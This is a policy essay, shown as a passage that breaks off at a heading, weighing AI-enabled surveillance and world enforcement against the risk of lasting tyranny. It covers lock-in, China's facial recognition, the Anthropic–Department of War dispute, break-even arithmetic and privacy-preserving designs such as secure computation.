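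In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan considered how several ways out of totalitarian rule might disappear together. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century survived hunger and mass murder, but they softened when new leaders no longer wanted to rule as Stalin or Mao had. People could also compare their lives with those in free and richer countries. Caplan feared that new technology would let rulers screen their successors for loyalty or live much longer, and that a world government would remove the outside comparison. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

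A ruler's death rarely ends a regime at once. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that when dictators died in office between 1946 and 2014, the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. Caplan's argument depends on a slower change, in which a successor keeps the regime but abandons its aims.

Human institutions drift as members die and their replacements reinterpret the rules. AI might prevent this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of someone's values and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years. A digital system can store many copies of its instructions and correct any copy that differs from the majority. With 11 copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, the chance of losing the majority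 would be about one in two billion per check. AI systems built to follow the instructions would then apply them to new situations. The argument is about what is possible, and it applies equally to a constitution that protects freedom.

Foreign rivals could still defeat such a regime unless it ruled the world or had defences they could not overcome. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that defence might become permanently easier than attack, especially if people settle other star systems that are hard to invade. Stronger defences would help against a terrorist with a pathogen, but in war they would also protect a tyrant from foreign armies trying to overthrow him.

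### When rulers no longer need people

Most of the paths in the table depend on people refusing to do what a ruler needs. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had thousands of armed men ready, but some militia members had refused to report for duty and nobody gave the order to shoot. The regime collapsed within weeks. In Moscow in August 1991, hardliners who had seized power wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup failed.

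Suppose a massacre can go ahead only if 100 officers all obey, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.6 per cent. If machines cut the number of people needed to three, that chance rises to 86 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, because soldiers watch one another. This makes a large human army even riskier for a ruler, since one unit's mutiny can spread.

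Copies of the same AI model, by contrast, would probably all respond similarly to an order, so the whole force would either obey or refuse, and protesters might find no reluctant unit to win over. Until AI could also do the work of the engineers and chip makers who kept the machines running, the ruler would still depend on them, and they could refuse.

Governments need workers and taxpayers as well as soldiers. Rich countries collect about half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of which come from wages. A strike puts pressure on a government only if it needs the strikers. In 1980 and 1981, Poland's communist rulers had to negotiate with Solidarity, a trade union with about ten million members, because they could not run the shipyards and mines without the workers.

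*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose this influence without a coup, a hostile AI or a single dramatic advance. Each company that replaces workers with AI saves money, and each ministry that does so may work faster. Together these decisions could produce a state that gets its revenue from AI and has little need to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a related "tail risk", an unlikely but very harmful outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

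Oil states give some idea of what might happen. Several Gulf monarchies live mainly on oil revenue, which gives their subjects less bargaining power. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves, and it remained one. Income that doesn't depend on workers may therefore do more to entrench an existing autocracy than to destroy a healthy democracy. The comparison is imperfect because Norway still needed people to run its army, courts and offices.

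*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. People losing their jobs might vote for limits on AI or block data centres while their votes and labour still mattered. The danger is greatest if each step looks harmless until they can no longer reverse it.

### What surveillance has done for existing autocracies

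The best quantitative evidence comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether unrest led local governments to buy facial-recognition AI, and whether the purchases reduced later unrest. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*, they catalogued 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and examined nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

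Places that expect trouble may buy more cameras, so a simple comparison could mislead. The economists therefore used changes in the weather, which affect whether people go out to protest but are unrelated to local politics. Governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and where they had bought more of it, weather that favoured protest produced less unrest. Repression also helped the industry that supplied the technology, because the companies that won the contracts developed more new software.

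The study makes a good case that facial recognition suppresses some local protests. But its data on unrest come from news reports, and China censors the news, so some of the measured decline could be a decline in reporting. A drop in local protests also doesn't show that the regime will last longer.

In late 2022, after the period the study covers, protests spread to several Chinese cities. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) traces them partly to the Health Code, an app that rated people green, yellow or red during the pandemic and could confine them to their homes. People received red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In Henan province, officials reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. The system was built to prevent a disaster, but it also gave local officials a way to suppress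 complaints. In December 2022 Beijing lifted most of its restrictions, but the police also detained some protesters.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think such reversals are hard to avoid. A regime that sets its software to catch more opponents also punishes more innocent people, who may then turn against it, while a less sensitive setting misses real opponents. They argue that better AI cannot remove this trade-off, because dissidents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials falsify data to please their superiors. They consider a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach".

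A dictator can stay in power with imperfect surveillance. Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, most of them innocent of any plot, and the Soviet Union lasted another half-century. A regime can also survive if it misses most of its opponents, provided they can't organize. Preventing a catastrophe is harder, because one missed plotter might be enough to cause it. Surveillance could therefore become good enough to keep a tyrant in power long before it was good enough to protect civilization.

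Stronger AI would also weaken some of the limits that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. Software that examined raw footage would depend less on what local officials chose to report. Coded language might not hide much from a system that could interpret a whole conversation. People forced to wear cameras couldn't leave them at home. Opponents could still keep their thoughts to themselves, so the regime might not know how many people hated it.

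Iran's recent history shows that a regime can survive even when its surveillance fails. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who did not cover their hair, but many women kept defying the rule. In January 2026 the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. To do this, it still needed men willing to shoot. A ruler who could replace those men with machines would depend much less on predicting who will rebel.

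### Harms short of tyranny

Surveillance can change people's behaviour even if the government never punishes anyone. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by at least a fifth after Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013. Reading those articles was legal. Some of the fall may have had other causes, but Penney found no similar drop for less sensitive topics.

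The effects can also last for decades. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of district borders, because the Stasi's district offices recruited informers at different rates. Long after reunification, people in the counties with more informers trusted strangers less and were less likely to vote.

Loss of anonymity would make it dangerous to expose a government's crimes. Mark Felt, the deputy head of the FBI, helped reporters at the *Washington Post* investigate the Watergate scandal, which forced President Nixon to resign in 1974. Felt sometimes met one of the reporters, Bob Woodward, in a parking garage at night, and he kept his role secret until 2005. With universal recording, the White House could have identified Felt by searching for the people Woodward met.

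Perfect enforcement would also prevent some lawbreaking that later generations approve of. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, and sex between people of the same sex was illegal in parts of the United States until 2003. Many couples broke these laws in private. Their relationships gave friends and relatives reasons to doubt the laws, and gave the couples a reason to campaign against them. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued in 2013 that people could hardly have decided to allow same-sex marriage if nobody had ever experienced a same-sex relationship.

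Democratic support for a law would not always prevent this harm. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. That year, Virginia police arrested Richard and Mildred Loving in their bedroom for having married, and their case led the Supreme Court to strike down such bans in 1967. Bostrom's threshold of 99 per cent opposition might narrowly have spared the Lovings, but a government could use the same equipment to enforce laws with much less support.

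Most lawbreaking has no such value. Preventing nearly all murder, rape and child abuse would do enormous good, and people who now live in fear of violence would gain freedom. The loss comes from enforcing every law equally well, including those society hasn't yet recognized as bad.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US government fought over who should decide how the government uses AI to watch its own citizens. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, had used special versions of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. The contracts banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without human control.

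The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, AI could build profiles of millions of people from the personal data that American agencies already buy.

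Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the department argued law and military policy already covered the limits Anthropic wanted. The department also objected to giving a supplier a veto over military decisions. Anthropic could not have blocked any particular use, because the limits existed only in the contract and the company could not directly see what the department did with Claude.

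At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military business, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

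Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude on classified networks. It said it had sought similar protections, but it later had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Scientific American reported that OpenAI added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public.

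Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Two civil-liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), supported the company with a brief on how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of using AI to analyse it. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department could choose another supplier but could not punish the company in this way.

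The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case.

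The government did not ask for permission to break the law, and there are good democratic reasons not to let a company overrule elected leaders. But the dispute shows that a supplier's refusal is a weak barrier when a rival can take over the contract within hours. Public criticism and employees' objections did more to limit the replacement, but they work only where people can safely object.

### Why tyranny might still end

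AI could also strengthen a ruler's opponents. It could help defendants find errors in the evidence, help journalists search leaked files, or translate reports of abuse for readers abroad. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect citizens to learn how surveillance systems work and how to get around them, though they accept that regimes have far more resources. They also see a role for courts. Moscow police used facial recognition to identify Nikolay Glukhin after he staged a one-man protest on the metro in 2019, and in 2023 he won his case at the European Court of Human Rights. The ruling set a precedent for other European countries, but Russia had already rejected the court's authority.

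Rulers may also fail to control their own systems. A dictator who replaced his generals with AI would no longer fear a generals' coup, but he would have to trust the people who trained the AI and hope that nobody had hacked it. The system would also have to remain obedient for a very long time. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of failing badly enough to end the regime, the regime would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. His subjects might not benefit from such a failure, since an AI that stopped obeying a dictator might not obey anyone else either.

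A third reply is that permanent tyranny might at least be less violent than past ones. Many dictators have killed because they feared rivals, and a regime that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a ruler who expects to stay in power also has a selfish reason to let his subjects prosper, because he can tax them for longer.

But fear is only one motive for mass murder. The Nazis killed most of their Jewish victims between 1941 and 1943, when they faced no serious threat from those victims or from revolt in Germany. Olson's argument also depends on the ruler needing his subjects' work. If machines produced his wealth, he could let people starve without becoming poorer.

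## How should catastrophe be weighed against tyranny?

Strong enforcement might save civilization from a catastrophe and later help a tyrant stay in power. Bostrom does not judge whether the protection outweighs the risk of tyranny. Anyone who has to decide needs at least a rough way to compare the two.

### A break-even rule

Suppose governments are considering strong enforcement, such as the High-tech Panopticon backed by a world authority, for the next 50 years. The comparison needs five numbers:

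- q is the chance that a vulnerability opens in that time.
- d is the chance that it leads to devastation if nobody does anything.
- e is the share of that risk that enforcement removes.
- t is the added chance of lasting tyranny.
- k is how bad lasting tyranny would be relative to devastation, so k = 1 means equally bad.

Enforcement cuts the chance of devastation by q × d × e and adds an expected harm of t × k. It is worth having when q × d × e is greater than t × k.

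If q is 10 per cent, d is 80 per cent and e is 50 per cent, enforcement lowers the chance of devastation from 8 to 4 per cent. If tyranny is as bad as devastation, enforcement is acceptable as long as it raises the chance of tyranny by no more than 4 percentage points. If tyranny is five times as bad, the limit is 0.8 points. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. The table starts with the same values and k = 1, and changes one input at a time.

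| Input | Low value | Acceptable t | High value | Acceptable t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1 per cent | 0.4 points | 50 per cent | 20 points |
| d | 50 per cent | 2.5 points | 100 per cent | 5 points |
| e | 10 per cent | 0.8 points | 90 per cent | 7.2 points |
| k | 0.25 | 16 points | 17 | 0.2 points |

The answer depends most on k, which has two values because the catastrophe might or might not kill everyone. If it killed 15 per cent of people, who lost 40 years of life each, and made the survivors' lives half as good for 20 years, the average loss would be about 14.5 years of good life per person. A tyranny that made everyone's life a quarter worse would do the same harm in 58 years. In a thousand years it would do about 17 times as much, so k would be about 17. But if the catastrophe killed everyone, it would also prevent all future lives. A permanent tyranny would take away only a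 quarter of the value of those lives, so k would be 0.25.

Two people could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about enforcement, because one cares more about future generations or thinks oppression is worse. Research can't settle that disagreement, but it has a better chance of narrowing the range for q, which makes the second-largest difference.

The rule leaves out the everyday effects of enforcement, which could matter as much as the extreme ones. On the same scale, cutting the risk of devastation by 4 points is worth about seven months of good life per person. If being watched made life 1 per cent worse, each person would lose the equivalent of six months over 50 years, even if no tyrant ever took over. Bostrom thinks people who felt permanently "on the record" might become more guarded and conventional. But he also expects less crime, milder punishments and more trust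 between strangers, which could easily improve life by more than 1 per cent.

A world government might also prevent some unwanted results of competition. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that competition can push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers, for example, were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers won the fights over land. A world government could ban practices that spread in this way. Assadi cautions that trying to prevent such a future may be futile or create serious risks of its own.

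Enforcement might also prevent some tyrannies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that better surveillance could expose coup plotters as well as bioterrorists. So t has to be the net change in the chance of tyranny, which could be smaller than it first appears.

### Could enforcement raise the risk of catastrophe?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who hopes that faster progress will produce defenses against dangerous inventions, argued in 2022 that a world surveillance state would probably raise the total risk. If he is right, such a state would not be justified even for someone who doesn't care about freedom.

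He reasons that such a state could prevent catastrophes only while it kept power, so it would have to crush anyone who threatened its rule. He thinks at least 15 per cent of the population would probably resent and resist it. Killing all of them would itself be devastation by Bostrom's definition. In the example above, a 4 per cent chance that the state would kill that many people would cancel the whole benefit.

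No government has killed 15 per cent of the world's people, but the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's in less than four years. If a world government did the same, people would have nowhere to flee, and no neighbour could invade to stop it, as Vietnam stopped the Khmer Rouge in 1979. But most dictatorships have killed a far smaller share of their people, and resentment doesn't usually turn into rebellion. Tabarrok shows that the calculation should include mass killing by the state, but not that such killing is likely.

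His second worry is stagnation. When merchants and industrialists in Europe grew rich, they demanded political influence at the expense of the landowners. To avoid such challenges, a world state might suppress any invention that could shift wealth or power, including some that would have protected people. Suppose free researchers would have found a defence that cut d from 80 to 40 per cent. The risk without the state would then have been 4 per cent, the same as with it.

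Tabarrok also expects the state to develop dangerous weapons for its own use, so that it stays ahead of its subjects.

Bostrom predicts nearly the opposite about research. He argues that policing and global governance together would make it safe to keep inventing, because the authorities could stop people from using an invention destructively. The two sides disagree about whether officials with that much power would police only destructive acts. China has combined one-party rule with rapid technological progress for over 40 years, which counts against the idea that authoritarian states must stagnate. But China has to keep up with foreign rivals, which a world state would not have.

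Tabarrok's argument is strongest against a single state with nearly complete control. He accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and he thinks moderately more international policing of risky technologies could help.

### Could repression create more attackers?

Ćirković thinks totalitarian rule creates some of the would-be destroyers. He warns that tighter surveillance could radicalize more people, and that the greater danger would then seem to justify even tighter surveillance.

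Nobody has measured this effect, but there is some evidence that harsh security measures can backfire. In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2010) wrote that the United States could not release some Guantánamo Bay detainees because it feared that its own abuses had radicalized them. But interrogators had mistreated those detainees, and wearing a camera is much milder.

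How much radicalization matters depends on how well the system works. If enforcement stops half of all attackers, doubling their number cancels the benefit. If it stops 90 per cent, their number would have to grow tenfold, and if it stops 99.9 per cent, a thousandfold. The objection is therefore most serious for a system that people hate and attackers can often evade. A government might well end up with such a system, since surveillance would be easier to make intrusive than accurate.

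Ćirković accepts that an unlucky world might need surveillance like the Panopticon. He also hopes that people who turn against a totalitarian government will be easier to deradicalize than other extremists, because their opposition probably began with a sound moral instinct.

### A careful project or a panicked one

The rule compares enforcement with doing nothing, but governments might eventually act. In the more optimistic of Bostrom's two futures for the easy nukes world, civilization loses many cities but keeps some order. The survivors live with police raids, paid informers and perhaps execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. A society that refused surveillance to stay free could end up less free than one that accepted it.

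Bostrom therefore suggests that a well-intentioned project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. In that case t would be negative, and enforcement would pass the test no matter how bad tyranny is.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a crisis leads governments to build a surveillance system in a panic, and a 25 per cent chance that such a system ends in lasting tyranny. The risk of tyranny without a careful project is then 5 per cent. If a careful project carries a 3 per cent risk of its own and always prevents the panicked one, the total falls to 3 per cent. If it prevents the panicked one only half the time, the total rises to 5.5 per cent. The careful project has to prevent the panicked one 60 per cent of the time to break even.

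American history gives a reason to doubt that building a careful surveillance system in advance would prevent a panicked one after an attack. In 1978, after scandals over domestic spying, Congress set up a special court to approve wiretaps in national security cases. This system was fairly careful and was built in peacetime, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court's approval. The 1978 law did give critics a clear legal standard for judging the programme once newspapers had exposed it in 2005.

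Bostrom thinks that even if a surveillance project raised the risk of totalitarianism, the protection against catastrophe might be worth it. In that case, the decision again depends on the break-even rule, with a positive t.

### Keeping the system on standby

Bostrom suggests that governments might build the Panopticon in advance but leave it mostly switched off until a vulnerability appeared. The system would take many years to build, and a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond. Keeping it mostly off would spare people most of the everyday harms of being watched.

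Nick Bostrom admits that building the capacity for mass surveillance would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and someone acting from panic, malice or misplaced confidence could eventually use them against the public.

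Small yearly risks add up. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year that someone would use the system to establish a lasting tyranny, the chance over 50 years would be about 5 per cent, which is above the 4-point limit for k = 1.

A standby system would probably also protect people less well. Its operators would have had little practice with real cases, and they might not know anything was wrong until after the first attack. If the attack used a pathogen, switching on the cameras then wouldn't stop the spread.

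### Can governments switch it off again?

A mistake about enforcement is less serious if people can undo it. A legislature could set enforcement powers to expire after five years unless it votes to renew them. But a recent American case shows that surveillance can continue after the law behind it expires.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies monitor foreigners abroad without a warrant. Congress passed it in 2008, which gave a legal basis to part of what the NSA had been doing since 2001. It lapsed for the first time at midnight on 12 June 2026, after talks on extending it failed over one of President Trump's appointments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026).

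The surveillance could continue after that night. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that the government may continue surveillance under existing court orders for up to a year after the court issued them. Lawmakers and their aides say the court approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, which would allow it to run until March 2027.

Congress also lacked good evidence about whether to renew Section 702. It had made 56 changes to the law in 2024, but CyberScoop (2026) reported that two years later supporters and critics couldn't agree on what the figures showed. Estimating e and t for a system that nobody has built would be much harder than judging the effects of a programme that has run for 18 years.

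Congress could at least let Section 702 expire, because its members could vote against renewal without fearing arrest. An expiry date would offer little protection against a government that could use the surveillance to intimidate or remove the legislators who had to vote.

### The value of waiting

Passing the break-even test isn't enough reason to build the system immediately. Governments that wait might learn that no vulnerability is coming, and would then never have to risk tyranny.

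Suppose that t is 2 points and k is 1. Building now gains 4 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 2. If governments wait for a reliable warning, they build only in the one case in ten where a vulnerability opens, so the loss falls to 0.2 points. Their net gain is 3.8 points multiplied by the chance that the warning comes in time, so waiting is better if that chance is above 53 per cent. If building in a hurry raised the risk of tyranny from 2 to 10 per cent, the chance would have to be above 67 per cent.

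Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar case about AI risks in general in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He recommends limited rules now, while people find out whether the evidence justifies stronger ones. He says extreme measures without such evidence lead to a backlash, and he thinks this happened after the alarm about AI in 2023 and 2024. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be right, but first he wants better evidence of imminent danger, with enough detail to write rules that would work. His company would have to obey any such rules, so he has an interest in keeping them light, but this doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

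Bostrom answers that the evidence and the danger might arrive together. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might have to act before the danger was clear to everyone, since some people would deny it and officials might be unable to explain it without spreading the instructions.

Better forecasting would make waiting safer. Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show which inventions a player needs before making another. If researchers could see that certain discoveries led to an easily made weapon, governments could watch for those discoveries and prepare. He compares the task to that of a good mechanic, who knows which of a car's thousands of parts tend to fail. The comparison is optimistic, because mechanics learn from cars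 that have already broken down. Even a poor map might help with well-understood fields such as virology, but it would help much less with a discovery like nuclear fission, which surprised most physicists.

### Who gains and who loses?

The break-even rule adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. Waldron thinks talk of balancing liberty against security goes wrong by ignoring who is harmed and who benefits.

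He distinguishes two kinds of trade-off. In the first, the people who lose a little freedom are the same people who gain some safety. Seat belt laws work this way, and so does airport security, because every passenger goes through the scanner and every passenger is safer. In the second, some people lose their freedom so that others can feel safer, as when a passenger sees some Muslim men praying before a flight, complains, and has them removed.

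Waldron's gravest example is Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom British police shot dead on the London Underground in July 2005 because they mistook him for a terrorist. He lost his security as well as his liberty to a policy meant to make people secure. Waldron argues that rights exist to limit what a society may take from a few people for everyone else's benefit, so society shouldn't trade them off against other goods.

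The Panopticon combines both kinds of trade-off. Everyone wears a tag, just as everyone goes through the airport scanner, but only some people are imprisoned by mistake. Cutting the chance of devastation by 4 percentage points would lower each person's chance of dying in one by about 0.6 points. If the 820,000 people wrongly detained in the earlier example of a single check were chosen at random, each person's chance of detention would be one in 10,000. Almost anyone would accept that trade-off. But if all the detainees came from a group of 8.2 million people, such as chemists or members of an unpopular religion, each member's chance of detention would be 10 per cent, a thousand times higher, for the same protection as everyone else.

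The law professor Adrian Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, defends the idea of a trade-off between the two. He argues that a badly designed policy can be changed to improve both, but that once no such improvements remain, more of one means less of the other. This claim is about how much liberty and security a society can have in total, so it can be true without answering Waldron's point about whose liberty is given up for whose security. David Luban (2014), in *Eight fallacies about liberty and security*, says more bluntly that giving up someone else's rights for one's own security is no trade-off at all.

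Lucia Zedner's *Terrorizing Criminal Law* raises a more basic doubt about whether taking away liberties makes people safer. This is a doubt about e in the break-even rule.

Waldron accepts that a very large increase in danger may justify rethinking some liberties, though not the ban on torture. A weapon that could kill billions would surely create such an increase. His objection therefore doesn't rule out universal surveillance, but it counts heavily against locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. It also suggests that people whom the police wrongly stop or detain should be released quickly, and that everybody else should compensate them generously.

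### Anarchy and hierarchy as twin threats

The political scientist Daniel Deudney would object to weighing security against freedom from tyranny. His book *Bounding Power* traces a tradition of republican thought, from the ancient world to the founding of the United States, that treats both too little government and unchecked government as failures of security. People may be killed by their neighbours or a foreign army under the first, and by the government's police under the second.

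On this view, enforcement that replaced a 4 per cent chance of devastation with a 4 per cent chance of murderous despotism would have made nobody more secure. Deudney also argues that technology widens the area in which people need protection from both dangers. A city-state's walls once kept out most enemies, but nuclear missiles can cross an ocean in half an hour. He concludes that security now requires a world government whose members restrain one another instead of obeying a single ruler.

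Daniel Deudney uses the term "negarchy" for a political order between anarchy and hierarchy. His example in *The Philadelphian system* (1995) is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war on one another, but they kept their own governments and militias, and the federal army was small. No state had to fear conquest by its neighbours, and the central government was too weak to rule the states as a despot.

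This is an encouraging precedent for combining a low t with a fairly high e, but the union had two terrible failures. Because the states had the power to resist the centre, they could also fight it, and the union ended in a civil war that killed at least 620,000 people. By 1860 it also held nearly four million people in slavery. Its restraints protected governments from one another but left those people under something very close to lasting tyranny.

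A world government built on the same pattern would face a harder task. The early American states had little to fear from a neighbour that policed its citizens loosely. But if one person could make a pathogen that killed billions, a member state's freedom to refuse surveillance would endanger all the others. Each veto that made a world tyranny less likely would also make gaps in surveillance harder to close.

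## Can surveillance be built to resist abuse?

The chance that surveillance ends in tyranny depends partly on its design. When a system gathers everyone's records in one place, officials can easily use them for other purposes. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security is expanding facial recognition and social media monitoring, ostensibly for public safety, and using them to track journalists, legal observers and protesters.

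Some researchers think a better design could find an attacker without giving officials this power. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes "structured transparency", in which a system's designers decide in advance who may learn what, when they may learn it and what they may do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example. If the dog doesn't bark, the police learn only that the bag is safe, whereas an officer who opens the bag sees everything inside.

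### A search that reveals one thing

Suppose three laboratory products are harmless separately, but someone who buys all three may be making a pathogen. A different supplier sells each one. The police could collect and compare the three customer lists, but they would then know a good deal about what every laboratory was working on.

Secure computation lets several organizations calculate an answer from data that none of them can read. One method splits each record into meaningless pieces. Each supplier writes down 1 if a customer bought its product and 0 if not. It then picks a random number from 0 to 99 as the first piece, and chooses a second piece so that the two add up to the real entry once any hundreds are dropped. One piece goes to a court and the other to an independent privacy office. For a customer who bought all three products, the pieces might be:

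| Supplier | Real entry | Court's piece | Privacy office's piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 62 | 39 |
| B | 1 | 17 | 84 |
| C | 1 | 45 | 56 |
| Total, without hundreds | 3 | 24 | 79 |

An office can't learn what the customer bought from 24 or 79 alone, because each office's pieces are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99 whatever the customer bought. The two numbers add up to 103, which becomes 3 when the hundreds are dropped. A further calculation on the pieces can test whether the total is 3, so the offices learn only "yes" or "no" and never find out who bought just one or two of the products.

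The suppliers keep the only readable records, which they need for their business anyway. They check each customer's identity and sign each record electronically, so that nobody can use three names or slip in a false purchase. A judge, a health agency and a representative of the laboratories must all approve the exact question before anyone can run the search. These three approvers must also limit the number of questions, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify one customer out of a million.

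A match produces only a code number. Officials can turn it into a name only with a digital key split among five holders, any three of whom can use it together. The police then receive the name, and the customer is notified within, say, 90 days. The public sees how many searches the police ran and how many attackers they found.

To expose misuse, all five key-holders keep a copy of the search log, so no single holder can secretly delete an entry. Auditors can confirm that the computers ran the approved program by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Without these proofs, an auditor would have to see the purchases and would become one more person to watch. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

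Adding up purchases in this way takes fairly little computation. Running a large AI model on everyone's video would be much harder, since secure computation needs far more calculation or communication than ordinary processing. The search also finds only the combination somebody thought to look for, so a system that reveals nothing else can't alert anyone to a danger its designers didn't anticipate.

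### What could be proved?

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether surveillance and policing could prevent catastrophes while preserving or even strengthening liberal values. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". It would extend older protections such as search warrants and the separation of powers, and give institutions reasons to check one another.

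Nielsen's main example is the screening of DNA orders. As of 2024, members of the main industry group kept records of every order for at least eight years and did not have to encrypt them, which made the records a target for hackers and spies. In a system he describes, parts of which exist as a prototype, the screening service would check an encrypted version of each order. The encrypted records would stay locked unless, for example, a new pandemic pathogen appeared. An outside authority could then supply a key, like a search warrant, to find out whether anybody had ordered matching DNA.

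Nielsen uses "provable" for very strong guarantees, some mathematical and others practical. A mathematical proof could show that the court learns nothing from its random pieces as long as it doesn't combine them with the other office's, but not that a supplier entered its sales honestly or that the police treated a suspect fairly.

Publishing the list of dangerous combinations would show attackers what to buy, but if it stays secret, the public can't check whether officials have added paper and printer ink to catch people making leaflets. Garfinkel cites work by Joshua Kroll showing that an agency can often prove it is still using an approved procedure without publishing the details. But someone trustworthy still has to read the list before approving it.

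Nielsen regards the idea as a last resort. He thinks a version run by existing institutions might be as bad as the danger it was meant to prevent.

### Software that looks and forgets

A human inspector who searches a laboratory can't forget what was in the notebooks. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel argued that software could screen data that people would otherwise have to read. The sealed AI that might inspect laboratories under a treaty, for example, could report one suspicious experiment and delete the rest of the data. Software is also less likely than a person to snoop for private reasons. Some NSA employees had looked up partners or former partners, often enough that the agency had a nickname for it, "LoveInt".

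AI companies already use parts of this approach. Apple handles some AI requests on servers that keep no long-term record of them, according to a description quoted by Werdmuller. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarize conversations, leave out personal details and group similar ones together. Analysts see a group only if it includes enough different users. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam, even though no single conversation broke its rules. But this minimum would hide a lone plotter, so Clio's privacy protection hinders the kind of search Bostrom has in mind.

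A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep ChatGPT's output, including output from private chats that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison (2025) reports that a new order on 9 October 2025 ended this requirement, with some exceptions. If OpenAI had never been able to read the chats, the first order would have exposed much less.

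Privacy can also protect people who conduct surveillance from oversight. According to a statement quoted in *I want the deal that the US Government got*, Anthropic couldn't look for violations of its ban on mass surveillance because it had no access to the Department of War's prompts.

### A jury of 100 strangers

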